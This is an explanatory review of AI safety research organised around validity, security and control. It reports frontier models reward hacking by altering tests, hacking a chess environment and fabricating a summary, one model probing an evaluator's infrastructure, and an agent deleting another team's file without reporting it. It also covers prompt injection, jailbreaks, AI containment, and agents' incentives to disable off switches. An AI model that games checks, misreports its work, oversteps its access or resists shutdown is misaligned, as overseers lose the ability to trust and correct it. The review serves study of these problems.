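Russell and colleagues recommend measuring the cleanliness of the floor instead. Suppose the robot loses a point for each unit of dirt on the floor at the end of each cycle. The useful robot now scores 0, the best possible result, and the one that dumps dirt scores −200. Tipping over the plant no longer earns any points.

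Russell and Norvig admitted that measuring how clean a floor is would be harder than weighing dirt, and this opens a new loophole. The robot's score would depend on a sensor, perhaps a camera, and the robot could score 0 by covering the lens instead of cleaning. φ would then fail, because it includes the designers' assumption that the camera's reading matches the floor.

Even a perfect sensor would leave another problem, because ψ doesn't account for people wanting to use the room. Suppose the residents track in 2 units of dirt per cycle, after the robot has finished its round. A robot that cleans every time then scores −2 in each of 20 cycles, for a total of −40. A robot that cleans once and then parks in the doorway, so that nobody can come in, scores 0.

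### Learning what people value

In the document's long-term section, Russell and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down everything that matters to people across many domains. They give the example of turning an entire body of law into a utility function. Even a literal translation is far beyond current methods, and it would work badly because legislators expect people to apply the law flexibly, using values they already have. A sufficiently capable system trained by reward might also try to take control of its reward signal, much as the robot covers its camera.

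Their suggestion is that systems learn values while running, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from a person's behavior to a reward that would explain it. A common model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most:

P(a) = e^(βR(a)) / Σ e^(βR(b)).

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses action a, R(a) is how much they value it, and the sum runs over all available actions b. β (beta) measures how reliably the person acts on their values. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the action they value most.

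Suppose a homeowner can either vacuum the hall each week, which has value R, or leave it, which has value 0. If R is 2 and β is 1, the homeowner vacuums in e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 percent, of weeks. A system can't tell from this rate alone whether the homeowner likes a clean hall, because the rate depends only on the product of β and R. An R of 4 with a β of 0.5 also gives 88 percent. So does an R of −2 with a β of −1, which describes someone who dislikes a clean hall and usually does the opposite of what they want.

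The main objection to the method is that the same behavior fits many combinations of values and competence, and watching for longer doesn't separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that some absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible one.

Part of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every value and halving β changes no prediction and no ranking of the options, so it doesn't affect a robot's decision about whether to vacuum the hall. The ambiguity matters more when people are better at some choices than others. If someone chooses lunch reliably but a pension badly, a system that assumes the same β for both will mistake the pension error for a preference.

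Defenders of value learning can also point out that a system need not rely on passive observation. It can ask the homeowner, notice a complaint when the hall stays dirty, and hold off on drastic actions while several explanations remain plausible. People work out each other's values from similar evidence every day, which shows that the problem is solvable, but they rely on many shared assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. A machine needs a source for those assumptions. *Research Priorities* supplies one assumption when it describes the observed person as "rational or nearly rational." In effect, this becomes part of φ, and wherever it is false, the system may learn the wrong ψ. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore still needs correct assumptions, although a few assumptions about people may be easier to get right than a full list of their values.

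### Concepts that stop fitting

A system could also learn what people value and later find that the concepts behind those values no longer match its understanding of the world. Tegmark illustrated this in a 2015 workshop paper, which the document cites, with an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it promotes compassion and church attendance. After studying the brain, it concludes that souls don't exist, and it can no longer use its goal to decide what to do.

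The robot vacuum could face a milder version of this problem. It might at first define dirt as visible specks. If it later learns about bacteria, every floor would always count as dirty, and the robot would have to decide whether "clean" still means free of specks or now requires constant disinfecting. This differs from distribution shift because the floor can stay the same while the robot's description of it changes.

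Russell and colleagues hoped that concepts learned reliably enough could be used to build safer tasks and constraints. Today's language models handle everyday concepts like dirt fairly well. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how they will apply those concepts in unfamiliar situations, where people may disagree on what the concept should cover.

### Cheating by trained models

Nobody writes a complete ψ for a language model. Developers train it to predict text and then, often, to earn rewards, for example by writing code that passes a set of tests. The reward is the closest thing to a formal requirement, but it only partly determines the trained model's goals. The rest is unknown because nobody can yet reliably read it from the model's parameters.

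The best-studied symptom is cheating, which researchers also call reward hacking or specification gaming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tried to raise their scores on programming tasks by changing the tests or the scoring code. In another 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88 percent of its runs and never won fairly, according to Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026). The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs. The researchers had asked only for a win, against an engine the models could not beat fairly, so the results reflect the loose instruction at least as much as the models.

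*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. It counted an action as gaming if the action scored well and neither users nor developers intended it. In one task, a model had to summarize articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, noticed that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article.

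They also compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 43 percent in the non-coding settings and 301 percent in the coding ones, which most resemble the training tasks. This is good evidence that the training causes some of the cheating. But the older models were sometimes too weak to complete a hack, so part of the increase may reflect ability rather than inclination.

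Test designers have found several ways to make cheating easier to detect. ImpossibleBench, as *Truthgate* (2026) describes it, turns programming problems into versions that no honest solution can pass, so a pass is evidence of cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming projects with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features as a real user might. All the leading agents did nearly perfectly on the visible tests and worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some of that gap could come from ordinary bugs, and the difference in pass rates doesn't show how much is deliberate gaming.

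The UK AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system within set rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that training methods matter more. In one task that was accidentally unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. When asked about their cheating afterward, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

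AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that 72 percent of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. At that rate, a monitor that relied on stated rationales would miss more than a quarter of those episodes.

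The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and covers 20 models. The scenarios span 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
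|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

One of the scenarios closely resembles the vacuum example. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

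The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences near the top mean little, but chance can't explain a gap between 1 percent and 60 percent. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers cannot train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. The low rates show that severe cheating is not inevitable in a capable model, but they apply only to these 25 scenarios. Readers can't directly compare rates across the tests described here, because each test defines cheating differently and uses tasks of different difficulty.

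### When a model learns a different goal

The vacuum's designers chose the wrong measure, and the robot pursued it. A trained system can also go wrong when the reward is right. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

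"Validity" does not obviously cover this case. By the 2015 definition, a validity problem arises in a system that meets its formal requirements. If the requirement is to reach the coin, this agent fails it, and the fault seems to belong under verification. But the agent may well satisfy the requirement "if the coin is at the far right, the agent reaches it," in which case the problem is that the assumption φ is false. Russell and colleagues evidently intended a broader reading of validity, since they ask in their long-term section on it which kinds of "unexpected generalization" would be most problematic in very capable systems.

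So the category can include learned goals, but it fits them poorly. Engineers normally write φ before they attempt a proof, whereas no one knew that the CoinRun agent depended on the coin's position until someone moved the coin. The remedy also differs, because CoinRun already rewarded the right thing. A better measure fixes the vacuum's behavior, but CoinRun's designers needed more varied levels or a way to find out what the agent had learned.

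Watching the agent in training would not have revealed which goal it had learned. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" lead to the same moves, just as liking clean halls and perversely disliking them lead to the same vacuuming.

The cheating results are ambiguous in a similar way. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave nine models 20 hard programming tasks, three times each, and removed every trace of the later official fix from the project's history. Nearly all the models searched for the answer anyway, some across the whole file system. A few of the commands Gui counts as cheating are fairly innocent, such as listing the installed libraries, but searching the history's raw storage for deleted fixes is not.

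Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" that models picked up in training environments where the answer had leaked. That is plausible, but Gui inferred it from the models' behavior without examining their training. A model might instead work out during the task that project histories often contain the answer. If Gui is right, developers can prevent much of the behavior by closing the leaks before training, but that will not be enough if models can work out the shortcut for themselves.

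## Security: can outsiders manipulate the system?

Russell and colleagues define security as preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties." The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun wanted to find out what the agent had learned, but an attacker could have moved it to make the agent fail. An accidental failure may be rare enough to tolerate, but an attacker who finds a rare failure can cause it at will.

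### Software flaws and secure hardware

The short-term part of the security agenda is only three paragraphs long. Russell and colleagues predict that as people rely on AI systems for critical tasks, these systems will make up a growing share of the *attack surface*, the points where an attacker can try to interfere. They also expect attackers to use AI.

An attacker who takes over the computer that an AI system runs on can change the system's decisions, however well the system was designed. Russell and colleagues therefore say that low-level security is closely related to verification and freedom from bugs. Their example is SAFE, a program run by the US military research agency DARPA to design a processor and its software together. In the SAFE design, each piece of data has a label, and the hardware checks the labels against a set of rules as software runs. One set of rules can stop a program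 from reading or writing outside the block of memory it is supposed to use, a protection called memory safety.

Russell and colleagues thought such systems could greatly reduce flaws like Heartbleed and the Bash bug, both of which had made news in 2014. In Heartbleed, a faulty encryption library did not check the length that a sender claimed for a message, so a server could reply with whatever lay next to the message in memory, sometimes including secret keys. A memory-safe machine would have blocked the read. The Bash bug is a less clear example. Bash, a program that carries out typed commands, also ran commands that outsiders had attached to ordinary settings. This did not involve reading past the end of a block of memory, so memory safety alone would not have helped. The designers would have needed another rule, such as never treating text from the network as a command. Russell and colleagues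 acknowledge that such systems cannot remove every flaw, and they suggest using them first where safety justifies the extra cost.

The rest of the short-term agenda treats machine learning mainly as a tool for defenders. It cites work on detecting intrusions, analyzing malicious software and finding likely errors in code. It also recommends research on how networked AI systems should decide which other systems to trust. It does not discuss attacks on machine learning itself.

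### Attacks on learning systems before 2015

Security researchers had studied such attacks for years. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts them by three properties. Its example is an intrusion detector, but the scheme works equally well for a spam filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) adds attacks on privacy.

| Property | Possible values | Example with a spam filter |
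|---|---|---|
| Influence | *Causative*: the attacker affects the training data | Sending messages that the filter will learn from |
| | *Exploratory*: the attacker leaves training alone | Rewording spam until it gets through |
| Violation | *Integrity*: harmful items pass as harmless | Spam reaches the inbox |
| | *Availability*: errors make the system useless | The filter blocks so much real mail that the user turns it off |
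| | *Privacy*: the attacker extracts confidential information | The filter's answers give away what was in someone's mail |
| Specificity | From *targeted* to *indiscriminate* | Blocking one competitor's offer, or blocking any mail at all |

Barreno and colleagues cite a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that limits how much causative influence a learner can withstand. It uses the same "probably approximately correct" framework as the sample bounds that Russell and colleagues discuss. A learner can generally keep its error rate at or below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. For an error rate of 1 percent, that is just under 1 percent of the data.

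Barreno and colleagues also worked out how much effort one causative attack would take. Their detector represents normal behavior as a ball with a fixed radius R, centered on the average of the data it has accepted so far. It flags anything outside the ball and retrains on anything inside. The attacker wants to drag the ball toward a harmful point until the detector accepts that point as normal. The best strategy is to keep adding points at the edge of the ball, on the side facing the target. If the detector starts with N legitimate points, the first attack point moves the average by R/(N + 1), the second by R/(N + 2), and so on. After M attack points the ball has moved by about R × ln((N + M)/N). To move it by D radii, the attacker therefore needs about

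M = N(e^D − 1)

points. With 1,000 legitimate points, moving the ball by one radius takes about 1,700 attack points, two radii take 6,400 and three take 19,000. The steep increase helps the defender, and it comes from the detector's long memory. If the detector discarded old data to keep up with changing conditions, later attack points would not lose their influence in this way. The model is pessimistic in another respect, since it assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data.

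Experiments on more realistic systems showed similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores messages by their words. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary vocabulary, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. A small percentage of attack messages in a training set of 10,000 was enough. In another experiment, an attacker added harmless traffic to a network, slightly more each week, until a detector that kept retraining on the traffic could no longer reliably recognize a real attack. Increases of 5 or 15 percent a week worked within a few weeks, while smaller ones took longer but were harder to notice.

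Exploratory attacks also worked. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) showed that carefully altered files could easily get past systems that look for malicious PDFs.

The priorities document used none of this work and cites nothing by Barreno, Huang or Biggio, although Barreno's team worked in the same computer science division at Berkeley as Russell. For malware analysis it cites a 2011 paper whose first author, Konrad Rieck, also co-authored a paper in late 2014 that attacked this kind of analysis. That paper, *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and Wressnegger; the posted copy is dated 2018), tested Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by behavior, and showed that adding a very small percentage of misleading samples could seriously disrupt its groupings. Russell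 and colleagues call their examples incomplete, so the omission does not mean that they considered such attacks unimportant. But a reader looking for research to fund would have learned only that machine learning can protect computers, not that machine learning systems also need protection.

### The linear account of adversarial examples

In December 2014, weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because deep networks respond to small changes almost linearly. Earlier explanations had instead blamed the networks' extreme complexity.

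A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose there are n inputs, the weights have an average size of m, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, each change increases the score, and the total increase is εmn.

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Take an average weight size of 0.01, chosen for illustration, and a change of 0.007 per input. That is the value Goodfellow and colleagues used for one well-known network, where it corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store. The score moves by

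0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a stop sign, raising it from −5 to 5.5 raises the classifier's confidence from less than 1 percent to more than 99 percent. In a gray picture of 28 by 28 pixels, weights and pixel changes of the same size would move the score by only about 0.05, so the large shift comes mostly from the number of inputs.

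Random noise of the same size is almost harmless, because most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.01, randomly raising or lowering each input by 0.007 typically moves the score by about 0.03, nearly 400 times less than the attack does. A tester who adds random noise to pictures could therefore conclude that the classifier is very stable.

Designers often build deep networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that an attack designed for linear models would therefore also work on deep networks, even though these are not linear overall. They tested this on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which left the digits readable to people. A one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9 percent of the altered digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 percent, with an average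 confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

The linear account also helps explain why a picture that fools one network often fools another. Networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights, so the same changes push their scores in similar directions. When the deeper network and a one-layer classifier both misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. For the deeper network and a much less linear type of classifier, the figure was 54.3 percent. This is lower, as the account predicts, but still far above chance for ten digits, so linearity probably doesn't explain every shared mistake, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged.

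*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible inputs and change slope at the boundaries. If the linear account held strictly, a picture and its altered copy would lie in the same region. They usually did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption, but it rules out only the strict version. The small pushes can still add up across many regions if the slopes mostly point the same way.

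Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), arguing that networks rely on patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label. As a test, they altered pictures so that a network misread them, relabeled the pictures with the network's wrong answers, and trained a new network on them. The new network still classified ordinary pictures far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained useful information. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could respond to these patterns in a nearly linear way.

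### Classifying adversarial examples

Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit sign. This is a security problem because the person caused the error deliberately, even though they had no unauthorized access to the car's computer systems.

Manipulation is also a validity problem. Engineers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on pictures that resemble its training data, so φ includes the assumption that the distribution won't shift. Huang and colleagues reported substantial evidence that attackers often try to break this kind of assumption. Once they do, an average error rate means little, because even if a classifier errs on less than 1 percent of random pictures, an attacker can choose only pictures it gets wrong.

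Verification can also protect against some attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues expected a classifier to ignore changes too small to matter, and neural-network verifiers now try to prove this property, called local robustness. A successful proof rules out every attack of that size on that picture. It does not cover the stickers, which change a few inputs by a lot, and nobody has a formal definition of every picture that a person would recognize as a stop sign.

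Control helps least. A car could let its driver take over whenever the classifier's confidence is low, but the network that misread the digits gave its wrong answers with very high confidence.

The four categories are therefore better understood as questions about a system than as separate kinds of failure. An adversarial example raises all four questions, and each suggests different work: studying what attackers can do, checking the assumptions about inputs, proving local properties, and designing a handover that doesn't depend on the classifier's own confidence. Researchers who divide their work by category may leave such a problem unassigned or put it in an unlikely category, as the companion survey did by listing adversarial examples under control.

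Whether errors are treated as accidents or attacks also affects how good a result looks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples, and its error rate on new ones fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. That would be a large improvement if the errors were accidental, but an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with ten altered pictures would have an 86 percent chance of fooling the network at least once.

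### How well defenses hold up

Published defenses against manipulated inputs have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from a single conference and defeated six completely and one partly. Defenses have since improved, but slowly. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best classifier correctly labeled about 74 percent of the small pictures in CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks, which could change each color value by up to 8/255 of its range.

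Language models have the same weakness in a different form. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them. Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defenses against these attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the defenses' developers had originally reported success rates near zero.

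The developers had mostly tested their defenses against fixed attacks, while Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defense. Huang and colleagues had already described security as a game in which the defender chooses a learning method and the attacker, who may know that choice, then responds. A defense that an expert team can break may still stop less skilled or less patient attackers. Defenses that come with a proof hold up against adaptive attacks, but only for the changes that the proof covers.

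### When the AI system is the attacker

In the long-term agenda, Russell and colleagues count the AI system itself as an adversary, although their definition of security leaves it out. They suggest running a system in a "container" that limits its effects on the outside world if researchers have not solved validity and control. If no general container works, they suggest designing the container and the system together.

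*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* develops this into several pages of questions. Some are about software, such as whether people can safely copy text from an AI's output or open its log files in ordinary programs. Others are about hardware, since a computer without a network connection might still send signals through radio waves or small changes in its power use. A third group is about the operators, and here the survey proposes experiments in which a person plays the AI and tries to talk someone else into releasing it, and systems that require two people to approve critical decisions. It also suggests tripwires that shut an AI down when, for example, it uses memory in unexpected ways.

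According to the survey, containment has limits because people will eventually want to use the system, and a system with harmful goals could behave well in the container to gain their trust. Being able to inspect its beliefs and goals may therefore matter even more than the container.

Containment fits the definition of security poorly, because the system is not an outsider and may not be under anyone else's influence. It still makes sense to study containment with security methods, because they assume an opponent who looks for weaknesses. The model that tried to reach the UK AI Security Institute's testing infrastructure is a small example of such an opponent.

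### Does AI make security easier or harder?

Russell and colleagues left this question open. AI systems will be complex, and attacks that use AI may be very effective. But AI could also help defenders, and more reliable basic software could make well-protected systems much harder to break into than those of 2015. They thought that "from a cryptographic perspective" the contest seemed to favor defenders. They did not explain why, but probably had encryption keys in mind. One extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the user. Most software gives defenders no such advantage, because an attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all.

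More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities entered the public record between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also says that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which means that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too, to about 1,400. The total measures how many flaws were discovered, and many of them probably existed for years beforehand.

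Finding flaws faster mostly helps a company that controls its own code and can send updates to its users. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company attributes the volume to language models.

Elsewhere, repairs have fallen behind. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4 percent of these had a recorded fix. Until the maintainers repair the rest, an attacker with a similar model could find and exploit the same flaws.

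## Control: can people correct the system once it runs?

Software maintainers who learn of a flaw can usually stop the program, repair it and start it again. Research on control aims to keep this possible for AI systems. In the short term, Russell and colleagues are interested in how people and machines should divide work and hand it over, and in the long term, in systems that may have a reason to resist correction.

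### Meaningful human control

The British organization Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, during the debate on autonomous weapons, to argue that people should keep control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" is there because a person can have formal control without being able to use it. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a target and sees only a label on a screen can't judge whether the label is right.

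Russell and colleagues list how to define "meaningful human control" as an open question about weapons, then use the phrase for AI systems in general without defining it. They mention having a person "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system takes it, or "on the loop", who watches and can step in.

They cite a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens that divides automation more finely, into ten levels. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to four tasks: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This helps explain the weapons operator's problem.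 The choice of action is at level 5, but the computer gathers and analyzes the information almost alone, so the operator has nothing to check its suggestion against.

Russell and colleagues also want research on how to apply human judgment "efficiently to the highest-value decisions." Suppose a hospital system proposes 2,000 drug orders in an eight-hour shift and a pharmacist has to approve each one. That leaves about 14 seconds per order. If only 50 orders need a pharmacist's judgment, each could get almost ten minutes. But the system has to pick out those 50, and the pharmacist never sees any it misses.

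### A handover that fails

The document suggests automated vehicles as a test bed for transfers of control. For example, a car might be driving itself along a highway at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) while its driver answers email. The sensors detect something in the lane 150 meters ahead. The software can't identify it, so the car sounds an alarm and hands over control. The driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. The car travels 150 meters in that time, so it reaches the obstacle at full speed as the driver starts to brake.

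An attentive driver who reacted in one second would have stopped in time. With the same brakes as in the earlier example, the car would travel 30 meters before the driver braked and 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 meters, while braking. The driver could take up to (150 − 56)/30, or about 3.1 seconds, to react and still avoid a crash. Engineers could prove that the handover is safe if drivers react within three seconds, but many may take longer, because drivers have less reason to watch the road when the car usually drives well.

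At a lower speed of 20 meters per second, a driver who takes five seconds to respond would need only 125 meters to stop. The car could also brake by itself as it sounds the alarm. Even at the original speed, it would then stop after about 56 meters, whatever the driver did. Handing control to the driver therefore makes more sense when the car can give a minute's notice, for example before it leaves the roads it has maps for, than in an emergency.

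Designers also have to decide whose commands the system should obey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep intelligent machines subservient. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that a capable agent may have a reason to prevent being turned off. An agent can't achieve most goals while it is off (in Russell's example, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"), so staying on helps it achieve almost any of them.

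Suppose a robot assigns a value of 1 to delivering a cup of coffee and estimates a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The trip then has an expected value of 0.9. If the robot can remove that risk by disabling its off switch, and doing so subtracts 0.02, the expected value rises to 0.98, so it disables the switch. The calculation is the same whatever the robot delivers. A robot with the goal of delivering coffee will also expect fewer coffee deliveries if its programmers change that goal to delivering tea, so it has a reason to stop them or to hide that its current goal is a mistake.

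The coffee robot has an incentive to resist shutdown even though it places no value on its own survival. This answers some critics, who have replied that a machine would resist only if someone gave it an instinct for self-preservation. A better objection is that the argument requires an agent that knows about its switch, can interfere with it and weighs outcomes in this way. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that nothing in the transformer architecture behind today's language models obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. The incentive to disable the switch can also be too small to matter. If the chance of shutdown were only 1 percent, the robot would lose more than it gained by disabling the switch.

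Russell and colleagues describe acquiring resources as another natural subgoal, because resources such as information, security and freedom of action are useful for many tasks. They suggest studying goals of limited scope, and agents that heavily discount the future and so gain less from accumulating resources. They also quote a 2008–09 AAAI panel that was skeptical of an intelligence explosion but wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems.

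### Corrigibility

A *corrigible* agent is one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The term comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which the priorities document cites. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* (2014), about three months before the open letter. According to Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to change it or switch it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure that any new agents it builds are also corrigible.

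To study the problem mathematically, they reduce it to a single shutdown button. The programmers have one utility function for the agent's normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
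- It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
- Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

A fixed reward for shutting down can give an agent a reason to resist shutdown or to cause it. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4, the agent loses 6 when someone presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent that. If shutdown is worth 15, the agent has a reason to alarm its programmers until they press the button. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the value of normal work changes. Winning the lottery, for instance, would raise that value and give the agent a reason to resist shutdown again.

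Stuart Armstrong's method of *utility indifference* adjusts the reward automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent's utility is

U_S + E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

E is the value the agent expects, given what it has done so far. On average the two U_S terms cancel, which leaves what the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The agent still shuts down when told to, because only U_S depends on what it does after the press. Before a press, it won't sacrifice any normal work to make one more or less likely.

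The agent now plans exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Making the machines obey the button takes some effort and is useless if nobody presses it, so the agent won't spend any time on it, which violates the requirement that other agents it creates also obey the button.

The other counterexample is a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. Suppose the agent builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10, and the agent receives the same amount as compensation after tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 10 to the agent, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. More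 generally, the agent has a reason to cause its own shutdown after any bad news.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They saw no easy fix for the machinery problem, because it results from the compensation the whole method relies on. They also pointed out that "shut down" is hard to define, since a machine that stops at once in the middle of a job might endanger the people nearby.

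Later work suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to this method. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this leaves them worse off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) drops one of the requirements and proposes making shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that learned how to escape human control would switch itself off. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might manipulate people into pressing it, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

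### The off-switch game

With utility indifference, an agent is at best neutral about its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that prefers to keep the switch. This agent tries to maximize a person's utility but is uncertain what that person wants, so it treats the person's decisions as evidence. Russell is a co-author of the paper, and FLI helped fund the work.

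The agent is considering an action. It can act without asking, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and letting the person approve it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the person knows which case is real and always decides correctly, the agent gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which makes it the best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

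Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e.

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. Above that, the agent does best to switch itself off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to people who make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The value of deferring never falls below 0 if the person sometimes blocks a good action but never approves a bad one. A person who approves every good action is still worth asking until they approve 75 percent of the bad ones.

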